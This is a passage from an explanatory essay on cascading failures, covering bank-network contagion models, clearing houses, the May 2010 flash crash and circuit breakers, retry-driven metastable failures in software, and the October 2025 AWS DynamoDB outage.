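| Two pairs | 2 | 8 | 2 | 26 |

The fully linked network's turning point is a loss of 40, the total capital of the four banks. A loss of 39 brings down one bank, and a loss of 41 brings down all four. In the ring, a second bank fails once the loss passes 20, a third at 30 and the fourth at 40. A supervisor who watched the fully linked banks absorb losses of 20, 30 and 39 would have good reason to think the network was safe.

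Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved the general result for any number of banks of equal size with large enough debts to one another. The threshold is the number of banks times the spare capital of each. If one bank's loss is below the threshold, the fully linked network is the safest and the ring is the most fragile. If the loss is above it, every bank fails in both networks, and a network divided into groups with few debts between them is safer.

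Acemoglu and colleagues explain the reversal by two shock absorbers. One is the spare capital of the healthy banks, which the fully linked network uses best because every bank contributes. The other is the money owed to outside creditors, which absorbs losses best when the failing bank has few links. In the pairs, the outside creditors lose 26 instead of 6 because fewer banks share the loss. Someone has to bear the whole 46 in every case, and if the state insures the depositors, taxpayers may bear some of the 26. They still consider the divided network better, because in their model each failing bank abandons investments that would have paid off later, so two failures destroy less value than four.

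The size of the debts matters as well as their pattern. If each bank had lent the others only 9 in total, none could lose more than 9 through its loans, so no failure could spread, whatever the pattern of lending. Several smaller losses can also have the same effect as one large loss. If two of the fully linked banks lost 21 each, the total of 42 would exceed the group's capital and all four would fail.

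Spreading a debt more evenly does not always help, even when the loss is small. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a bank whose losses fall mainly on two neighbours. If each neighbour has capital of 10 and together they must absorb 21, an equal split of 10.5 each ruins both. If one takes 12 and the other 9, the second survives.

### Sharing cash, and running out of it

Allen and Gale (2000) had compared the same three patterns fifteen years earlier in *Financial Contagion*, but with withdrawals of cash instead of losses on investments. They imagined four regions whose depositors need cash at different times. Each region's banks hold some cash and some long-term investments, which lose much of their value if sold early. Banks in different regions keep deposits with one another, so those facing many withdrawals can draw on those facing few. This works well as long as the regions together have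 enough cash.

The deposits move cash between regions but do not create any. If one region unexpectedly needs more cash than the whole system has to spare, every bank withdraws its deposits from the other regions to avoid selling its long-term investments. These withdrawals cancel out, so the region in trouble receives nothing. It sells its investments at a loss and may go bankrupt, and the deposits that other regions hold in its banks are then worth less.

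For suitable values in the model, the crisis stays in one region when each of the four is linked to all the others, reaches all four in the ring, and stops at two in the separate pairs. In the earlier example of four banks, each bank that failed reduced the loss by 10 before passing it on, but in Allen and Gale's ring the loss grows at every step because each bankrupt region also has to sell its long-term investments cheaply. A ring of a hundred regions would therefore be no safer than a ring of four once the first neighbour had failed. When every region is linked to all the others, each sells a little and the crisis stops.

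*Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) modelled how likely contagion is, and how far it spreads, in networks of arbitrary shape. It found that financial systems tend to be "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion may be unlikely but can spread extremely widely when it occurs.

When banks spread their loans across more borrowers, a cascade of failures is less likely to start but spreads further if it does. Suppose a bank with capital of 10 has lent 60 to other banks, and that a bank that defaults repays nothing. If the first bank lent 15 to each of four banks, one default would ruin it. If it lent 6 to each of ten, it could survive one default but not two. When every bank spreads its loans like this, a single failure usually goes no further. But if a handful of banks fail together, many others will have lent to two of them, and their failures will bring down still more.

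In the decade before 2007, the financial system had absorbed oil price shocks, wars and the collapse of internet shares. Gai and Kapadia conclude that its resilience to fairly large shocks should not have been taken as a guide to the future. Haldane adds that international finance had grown around a few highly connected hubs. Such a network withstands most random failures, since they tend to hit minor firms, but is vulnerable when a hub is in trouble. Years of failures among small firms are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a large one failed.

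Haldane also drew on a parable by the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, and an interruption makes the unfinished piece fall apart. One assembles each watch in a single run and finishes about 44 of every million he starts. The other builds groups of ten parts and then joins the groups, so he loses only the group he is working on when interrupted, and he completes about nine of every ten groups.

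For much of the twentieth century a US law, the Glass-Steagall Act, separated ordinary commercial banks from investment banks, which trade securities and arrange deals. Haldane thought that restoring this division might be the wrong remedy, or too narrow, but that its supporters were right to ask whether a different structure would make the system more robust. Dividing the system has a drawback in the four-bank example, where the two pairs contain a loss of 46 better than the fully linked network does but handle a loss of 28 worse.

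### Banks that had diversified alike

All of these models start with trouble in one place, but in 2008 many banks had lost money on similar assets at about the same time. This was a common-cause failure of the kind that affected independently written programs. If each of the four banks lost 12, all four would fail under any pattern of debts, even if they owed one another nothing.

Haldane attributed the similarity among financial firms to diversification, which means holding many kinds of investment to limit the loss from any one of them. Banks packaged loans into securities and sold them to one another, and firms of every type moved into whatever business was earning the most. International rules also encouraged them to measure risk with similar models. As each firm's investments became more varied, the firms became more alike. Between 2004 and 2007, the average correlation between the returns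 of global banks, insurers, hedge funds and other large financial firms was above 0.9, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. Most investments rise together in a boom, so this figure overstates how similar the firms' holdings were.

Suppose one bank lends only to home buyers and another only to shipping companies. Each has capital of 10, and each market has an independent 10% chance of a bad year, which would cost the bank lending to it 15. Each bank then has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. Now suppose the banks swap half their loans. One bad market costs each of them 7.5, and both survive. They fail only if both markets go bad, so each bank's chance of failing drops from 10% to 1%.

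But if a bad year costs 25 instead of 15, a single bad market costs each diversified bank 12.5, and they fail together. The chance that both fail rises from 1% to 19%. As with debts between banks, sharing losses helps when they are moderate but makes every bank fail when one is large. The swap creates no debt between the two banks, so a map of who owes what to whom would not show the danger.

Glasserman and Young doubt that debts between banks explain most of what happened in 2008. They think the days after Lehman's bankruptcy looked more like a run on funding than a cascade of defaults. They also point to the American savings and loan institutions, small lenders that specialised in home loans. Hundreds failed in the 1980s, at an estimated cost of $160 billion, although they owed one another little or nothing. They had all made fixed-rate loans when interest rates were rising, and many had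 then lent on commercial property in the same region. In August 2007, many hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within a few days as some of them sold shares, also without owing one another money.

AIG is the best evidence that losses could have spread through direct debts. Its debts to large banks were real, and the government paid them because officials feared a cascade. If that fear was justified, the rescue itself explains why few banks failed through direct losses. Glasserman and Young also find that researchers have not yet shown a convincing link between the usual measures of a network's shape and the stability of real financial systems, partly because even regulators lack detailed data on many of the debts. The available evidence supports the view that similar holdings weakened many firms together, while runs and fire sales caused most of the visible spread.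 It cannot establish how far defaults would have spread if governments had not intervened.

### Clearing houses

After the crisis, governments centralised part of the financial system. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that clearing houses should handle all standardised derivatives that firms trade privately. Derivatives are contracts, such as credit default swaps, whose value depends on the price or condition of something else. When A sells a contract to B, the clearing house, also called a central counterparty, buys it from A and sells it to B, so neither firm has to worry about whether the other can pay.

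A clearing house reduces the number of links between firms. Twenty firms that all trade with one another have 190 relationships to track, but only twenty if they trade through a clearing house.

A clearing house also allows netting, which means cancelling debts that offset each other. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 90. The debts total 290, and no pair of firms can cancel anything because no two owe each other. If all three use a clearing house, B's debt and claim cancel, A owes 10, and C receives 10. In the four-bank example, every bank owes 100 and is owed 100, so netting would remove all the debts between them. A loss of 46 would then bring down one bank instead of four, and its outside creditors would lose 36. Real debts rarely cancel so neatly, and a bank that borrows from another because it needs the cash cannot simply net the loan away. Haldane reports that even without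 a full clearing system, firms had reduced outstanding credit default swaps by as much as 30% by cancelling redundant ones.

A clearing house has to pay even when one of its members cannot, so it collects money in advance. Each member posts margin, a deposit that should cover the likely loss on its contracts during the few days needed to sell them to someone else. The clearing house settles gains and losses at least daily, which prevents a member from running up the kind of unpaid obligation that AIG had. Members also contribute to a shared default fund. If one member fails, the clearing house normally uses that member's margin and contribution first, then some of its own money, and then the other members' contributions.

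Central clearing passed a large test when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The London clearing house now known as LCH was clearing Lehman interest-rate contracts with a face value of about $9 trillion. It transferred or closed them within a few weeks, and Lehman's margin covered the cost, so other members lost nothing. Lehman's contracts outside clearing houses took years to settle.

A much smaller default ten years later used up far more of the protection. Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm handled contracts on Nordic and German electricity prices. Einar Aas, a private Norwegian trader and one of its members, had bet that the gap between the two prices would narrow. On 10 September 2018 the gap widened by about seventeen times its usual daily change. Aas could not supply the extra margin, and Nasdaq Clearing sold his contracts at an auction with only a few bidders.

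The loss exceeded what Aas had posted by €114 million. Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million from its own money, and the other members' contributions to the default fund covered the remaining €107 million, about two-thirds of that fund. Members then had to refill the fund within days, even if they had never traded with him. The layers of protection worked in the intended order, the clearing house honoured every contract, and no other member failed. However, one trader had been able to build up a position larger than his margin could cover, and in 2021 the Swedish regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for weaknesses in how it handled risk.

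Like AIG's collateral calls, margin calls come when cash is hardest to find. When prices swing violently, a clearing house asks many members for more money on the same day. Some may have to sell assets to raise it, which can start a fire sale. Higher margin in calm periods reduces these sudden demands but makes trading more expensive all year.

Haldane favoured much wider use of clearing houses, on the condition that the hub's own resilience was beyond question. A clearing house replaces many uncertain links between members with a hub that all of them rely on, so it must not fail. The largest banks belong to several clearing houses, and the collapse of one such bank could lead all of its clearing houses to draw on their default funds in the same week. If a clearing house exhausted its own protection, it would pass the shortfall to members already under strain, much as the fully linked network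 does when a loss exceeds its combined capital.

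## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In 2008, falling prices spread losses over days and weeks between banks that owed one another nothing. On 6 May 2010, a similar process took only minutes among computer trading programs. The programs belonged to different firms and exchanged no messages, but they all reacted to the same stream of prices and trading volumes. US share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day when they suddenly dropped a further 5 to 6%, then recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either movement.

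The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### An order tied to trading volume

The crash began in the market for a contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market, or to insure against a fall, without trading hundreds of individual stocks. Each contract was worth about $55,000, and all of them traded on one electronic exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

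Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the total value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. Press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to a New York Times summary reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital supplied the widely used program, and Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

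The company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

Tying sales to volume is usually cautious. A seller who accounts for 9% of a busy market is unlikely to move the price much, and the program slows down when trading is quiet. The rule assumes that high volume means many willing buyers.

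### How the selling fed itself

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They profit from tiny price differences and try not to hold much of anything for long. This led to a feedback loop:

1. The fund's program sold contracts, and fast traders bought some of them. At one point they held about 3,300 more than they had sold.
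2. To get back to their usual small holdings, they resold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total volume.
3. This trading added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Few investors wanted to buy and keep the contracts, so more of them went to traders who would soon resell them, and the price fell.

Volume counts trades, and a single contract that passes through ten pairs of hands adds ten to it. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and traders resell each contract from the fund m times within the minute. Then

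next minute's volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + m) × this minute's volume

| Resales of each contract (m) | Volume per minute settles at | Fund sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 11,000 | about 1,000 |
| 5 | about 21,700 | about 2,000 |
| 8 | about 52,600 | about 4,700 |
| 11 | never settles | keeps rising |

The factor 0.09 × (1 + m) corresponds to λ in the simple model of blackouts, where each failure causes λ more. Once it passes 1, at just over ten resales, the volume grows without limit. Nobody knows what m was on 6 May, and it would have changed from second to second. A program that also took price into account could have broken the loop by selling more slowly as the market fell.

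The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, while adding only about 200 contracts to their holdings. The regulators' staffs called this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and the value of waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

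Between 2:32 and 2:45 the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts. All the investors who were reducing their positions that day, including the fund, sold more than 80,000, while investors who were adding to their positions bought only about 50,000. The remaining 30,000 or so were far more than the fast traders were willing to hold.

### From futures to shares

Arbitrageurs, who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, bought most of those contracts. As they bought E-minis, they sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds those shares. This normally keeps prices in the two markets in line, but on 6 May it moved the selling from Chicago into the stock market. By 2:45:27 SPY had fallen by over 6%.

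At about that time, the trading programs of many firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell shares stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff at each firm then had to work out whether the data was wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether some disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading at worse prices, and many withdrew completely. Each pause was a sensible precaution, like the settings that disconnected Spanish solar plants at high voltage, but together the pauses removed buyers that other sellers relied on.

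For some shares, the only offers left were stub quotes, which firms post at absurd prices, such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to always quote a price. The consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price.

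### Who caused it?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the role of the fast traders using the CME's confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and classed 16 as high-frequency traders, which were very active but never held many contracts relative to how much they traded. In an early version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made the market more volatile.

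In the later, published version, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and that the second-by-second relationship between their trading and the price did not change during the crash. Slower intermediaries, by contrast, kept the contracts they had bought until after the worst was over. The paper does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators' staffs had based part of that account on the paper's first version.

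Nanex, a company that sells market data, rejected the official account. According to ai-CIO, a trade publication, Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading records, and Nanex concluded that most of the fund's sales came during the rebound and that the program had avoided pushing the price down. Nanex blamed the firms that bought the fund's contracts and dumped them in bursts of 2,000 or more. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Nanex's chief executive, Eric Hunsader, pointed to one trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds.

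By the regulators' own figures, the fund had sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, so slightly more than half came later. The disagreement about timing is therefore smaller than it seems. The more important question is how the program sold the first 35,000. Nanex said it had only posted offers and waited for buyers. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen, who also had the fund's data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price and can push it down. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, conceded that the reselling had played a part but called the fund's order the first domino to fall.

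In April 2015 US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' home. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would see more selling than there really was. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he pleaded guilty to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received only a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government find other cheats.

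According to Hedgeweek, a court found that his program's orders on 6 May were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all waiting offers to sell. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which is weaker than admitting that he caused the crash. The program's orders also disappeared at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested the case against Sarao with the full record of E-mini orders, including those that never led to a trade. Waiting sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but only well above the current price, and such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and found that the fund's order and the nervous market were enough to explain it. They could not rule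 out that some program was tracking those distant orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows how the programs worked.

The fund's order probably triggered the crash, and the fall was probably so deep because of the fast traders' ordinary behaviour and the shortage of buyers willing to hold what they bought. But in a market that thin, a different large order might have triggered a similar crash.

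### Connected by a price

The crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning. The fund's program sold at the rate its users had set, the fast traders kept their holdings small, the arbitrageurs closed price gaps, and the share-trading programs stopped at their limits. Sarao's illegal program also did what he wanted. The case fits Leveson's distinction between reliable parts and a safe whole well, though the fund's choice to ignore price was still poor.

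The firms' programs were nevertheless tightly coupled through a public signal that anyone could read and that every trade altered. A map of the links between the firms would therefore have shown almost nothing, whereas banks in 2008 could at least have looked for contagion through debts by mapping who owed what to whom.

The CME published every E-mini trade and the offers closest to the current price, but left out the most useful fact, which was who was behind them. A program could detect that volume had jumped, but not that a small group of accounts was passing the same contracts around. Testing each program alone on past data would also have missed the danger, because past data does not change in response to the program's trades.

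### Five seconds

At 2:45:28 the CME's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The software, called Stop Logic, checks for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. If executing such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent, trading pauses. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders but not trade. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

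When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the plunge. The fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts during the rise, finishing at about 2:51. The pause left the seller in the market, but it seems to have given buyers time to return, and for five seconds there were no new trades for any program to react to.

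Aldrich and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the recovery. During the crash, reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because the data looked wrong and returned once they knew why. The paper leaves open whether the label or the pause mattered, and the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

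The CME could halt all E-mini trading at once because the contract traded only there. Shares traded on many exchanges with no common pause for a single stock, so each firm stopped trading when it reached its own limits. The CME's halt worked better that afternoon than the separate halts by dozens of firms.

### Halts since 2010

A circuit breaker automatically halts an interaction when a measured limit is passed, and some researchers now propose them for networks of AI agents. The US stock market introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, but in 2010 the smallest fall that could trigger them was 10% in the Dow Jones index, and after 2:30 p.m. a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

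Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares within weeks of the flash crash, and both these and the market-wide halts took roughly their present form in 2013. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Each share must also trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. If it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

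On 24 August 2015 the pauses for single shares disrupted trading in funds that held those shares. The S&P 500 fell by about 5% in the first minutes of trading, too little to halt the whole market, but the SEC's staff counted 1,278 separate halts in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and, like SPY, trade as if they were one. Arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. With some of those shares halted or not yet open, they could not tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves against a loss, so many stopped trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly lost more than 20%, several times the fall in the index.

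The market-wide halt stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, each time after a 7% fall. The index did not reach the 13% limit on any of those days. Prices did not bounce back as they had in 2010, and on three of the four days the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Investors were responding to real bad news, and although a pause can bring back missing buyers, it can't make companies worth more. A working group of exchanges and other firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

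Halts can also cause some of the selling they are meant to stop. Suppose a fund plans to sell shares gradually during the day, the market is down 4%, and trading will halt at 5%. A halt could leave the fund unable to sell, so it has reason to sell everything now, while buyers have reason to wait. All the funds are watching the same limit, and if enough of them think this way, the market reaches 5% when it might otherwise have steadied at 4%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

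On 4 January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall in its main index of large companies, and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both limits that day, the second only a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, and Chinese shares had often moved by 5% in a day during the previous year.

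Other things were driving prices down that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, so nobody can say how much of the fall the rule caused. The working group that reviewed the American halts of March 2020 found no clear sign of a magnet effect. The Chinese regulator suspended its rule on the evening of 7 January, after four days of trading.

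## Monoliths, microservices and the AWS outage of October 2025

The trading programs of May 2010 had different owners and affected one another only through prices. A large online service also consists of many programs, but one company usually owns them all, and they call one another directly over a network. The company can therefore choose how finely to divide its software and what each program does when a call fails. On the night of 19 October 2025, automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted the network address of one database in one region. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but customers had trouble for almost twelve more hours.

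### Two ways to build the same service

A monolith is software that a company builds, tests and runs as one program. Microservices are small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. A shop's website could be a single program, or separate programs for the catalogue, the basket and payments.

With separate programs, the payments team can release a new version without waiting for other teams. Before a holiday, the shop can run extra copies of just the catalogue. If payments crashes, customers can still browse.

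Inside a monolith, a call from one part of the code to another is almost instant and rarely fails unless the whole program does. Microservices call each other over a network, where a request may arrive late or never, or the work may be done but the reply lost, and the caller cannot tell which has happened. If the basket program gets no reply about a payment and sends the request again, the customer may pay twice, unless the engineers have designed the payment program to ignore repeated requests.

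Services that depend on one another also have a lower combined availability, because all of them must work at once. The chain of dependencies may be longer than any team realises, because each service a program calls may depend on others.

### Segment's move in both directions

Segment, now part of the communications company Twilio, collects data on what people do on its customers' websites and apps. It forwards each event to outside services, which it calls destinations, such as Google Analytics. Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018) explains why Segment's engineers split their software into more than 140 services and then merged it back together.

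The first version took events from a single queue and sent them to each destination in turn. When a delivery failed, the event went back into the queue for another try. If one destination stopped responding, its failed events filled the queue and delayed new events for every other destination.

Segment's engineers therefore gave each destination its own service and queue, so that a backlog at one no longer delayed the rest. They also separated the code for each destination, because one broken test had been preventing releases for all of them.

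But the services still shared libraries of common code, for example to find a user's name in an event. Improving a library meant testing and releasing dozens of services, so engineers in a hurry updated only the one they were working on. Eventually every service was using different versions. Some services handled a few events a day and others thousands a second, and on-call engineers had to add capacity by hand when a small one suddenly became busy. The company was adding about three destinations a month, each with a new service to maintain. Three full-time engineers spent most of their time keeping the system running.

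The merger put all the destinations into one program with one version of each library, and a new system replaced the separate queues. One engineer could release a change in minutes, and the large pool of servers handled sudden increases in traffic to any destination. A year later, the engineers counted 46 improvements to the shared libraries, compared with 32 under the old arrangement, though they did not say how long the earlier period was.

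In return, they gave up some protection against faults, because a bug in the code for one destination could now crash the service for all of them. The monolith still ran as more than 3,000 processes, but they all contained the same code and the same bugs. Twilio accepted the chance of a larger failure to get rid of frequent small ones, and its engineers were still working on isolating faults inside the single program. Their account does not show whether serious outages became more or less common.

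Amazon's Prime Video merged one of its distributed systems into a single process in 2023. According to Docker, a company that sells tools for packaging software, this cut the system's costs by 90%.

### How retries multiply

When a call fails, the simplest response is to try again. This works well for brief, random faults, and it makes an overload worse.

Suppose a website's front end calls an orders service, which calls a stock service, which calls a database, and each caller tries up to four times. If the database is overloaded and rejects every call, the stock service calls it four times and then reports a failure. The orders service then calls the stock service three more times, which brings the database's total to 16 calls. The front end does the same with the orders service, so one customer's click produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the overloaded database.

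Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a system five layers deep, where three tries at each layer multiply the load by 243. It calls retries selfish because each client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Clients have almost no way to coordinate how many retries they send in total.

Retries from a single layer can also overload a server more and more, even when customer demand stays constant. In an example from Google, a server that rejects anything above 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 new ones every second. The caller retries the 100 rejected requests a second later, so the server then rejects 200, and 300 the second after that.

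### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overload of this kind may continue after the extra traffic has gone. Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A trigger pushes the system into overload, and the system's own reaction, such as retrying, keeps it there. Before the trigger, the system is in what they call a vulnerable state: it works normally but could not recover from a large enough shock.

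Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The client resends a request if it gets no answer within four steps. The server caught up after a short surge in traffic. After a longer surge, the backlog kept growing even though the client was back to sending only 30 new requests per step.

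The turning point is a queue of about 140 requests, which takes the server four steps to process. With a longer queue, every new request waits more than four steps, so the client sends it at least twice. The server then receives 60 or more requests a step and falls further behind. A surge to 60 requests a step would build up this queue in about six steps. A three-step surge would leave a queue of 75, which the server could clear in another 15 steps with its spare capacity of five requests a step.

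Neither program in the simulation is faulty by itself. The client repeats requests that seem to have failed, and the server answers whatever is in its queue, including repeats of requests it has already answered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define the underlying fault as a cycle in which each part's attempt to recover disturbs another part. They also describe a case without the usual overload, in which the number of active servers at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users kept rising and falling.

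Companies often deliberately run systems in a vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

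Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and AWS. About 45% of the triggers were either hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as a bad setting. Load spikes were involved in about 35% of the incidents, and almost half of the incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers usually had to cut the load to end a failure. Failures most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted over three days.

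The researchers chose the 22 incidents because they fitted the pattern, so the sample cannot show how common it is. Their finding that metastable failures caused at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade is better evidence of that. The study also did not compare monoliths with microservices. In the Twitter case, the work of freeing unused memory kept a service overloaded, which can happen inside a single program.

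Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, welcomed the research but thought it overstated how new the idea was, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about the problem.

### How DynamoDB lost its address

AWS groups its data centres into largely separate regions. DynamoDB is a database that customers use directly and many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of servers. AWS changes these addresses constantly as it adds servers, replaces broken ones and spreads traffic among them, so it has automated the job.

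According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing which servers should receive traffic. Another, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that the loss of one would not stop the updates. The failure in Northern Virginia involved two of them:

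1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and began to apply it. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest.
3. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
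5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed every server address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition, because the result depends on which program runs first.

AWS duplicated the Enactor as a safety measure, and this made the race possible. A single Enactor working through one plan at a time could not have overwritten a newer plan with an older one, although AWS would then have had no spare if it failed. The case fits Perrow's warning that people can easily see the benefit of an extra safety device but not its possible interactions. Checking a plan's age again at the moment of applying it would have been a simple local remedy.

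### Why recovery took until the afternoon

DynamoDB's address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored it by 2:25 a.m. Most of the disruption after that came from services that had fallen behind.

| Pacific time, 19 to 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the missing address as the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | The address is back, and the backlog overwhelms the program that manages physical servers |
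| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting that program |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers start again, but many requests still fail |
| 6:21 a.m. | New virtual servers are slow to get network connections |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers stop load balancers from automatically removing capacity |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network connections for new servers are back to normal |
| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers have lifted the last limits on starting servers |
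| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovers |

The longest delays involved EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program needs a lease on a physical machine to start a new virtual server there. The lease is a temporary claim that the program must renew every few minutes. Each renewal needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the night.

When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew all the leases in the region. There were so many that the attempts expired before it could finish them, and each expired attempt went back into the queue. Suppose such a program can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. If it works on 20,000 leases at once, each is only a quarter finished when time runs out, and the program has to start again. AWS called this a congestive collapse. It also meets the definition of a metastable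 failure, because the overload continued after the trigger had gone. AWS had no recovery procedure for it, and engineers spent nearly two hours trying other remedies before they limited new work and restarted the program to empty its queues.

The next backlog was in the system that connects new virtual servers to the network. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began sending health checks to servers that were not connected yet. The checks alternated between failing and succeeding, even when the equipment was sound. Each failure took capacity out of service, and the changing results put extra load on the checking system, which then removed still more capacity. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy capacity returned to service.

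The effects customers noticed seemed unrelated to a database. People phoning call centres that used Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

In September 2015, DynamoDB failed in the same region and disrupted other services that relied on it, as described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. Huang and colleagues classify that incident as a metastable failure.

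### What kept working

Existing virtual servers in Northern Virginia kept running because they did not need DynamoDB or a new lease. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies throughout, although changes were slow to copy between them and the tables in Northern Virginia.

The outage affected other regions in a few ways. Some customers elsewhere could not sign in to AWS's control panel because their sign-in went through Northern Virginia. Redshift, a service for analysing data, had a defect that made it look up some users' permissions there, so for about an hour and a half those users could not run queries in any region.

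AWS's support centre switched over to its backup in another region as planned. But a system that supplied account information was returning wrong data, which locked out legitimate customers. Engineers had designed the support centre to keep working if that system didn't respond, but had not prepared for it to return wrong data.

### Remedies and their limits

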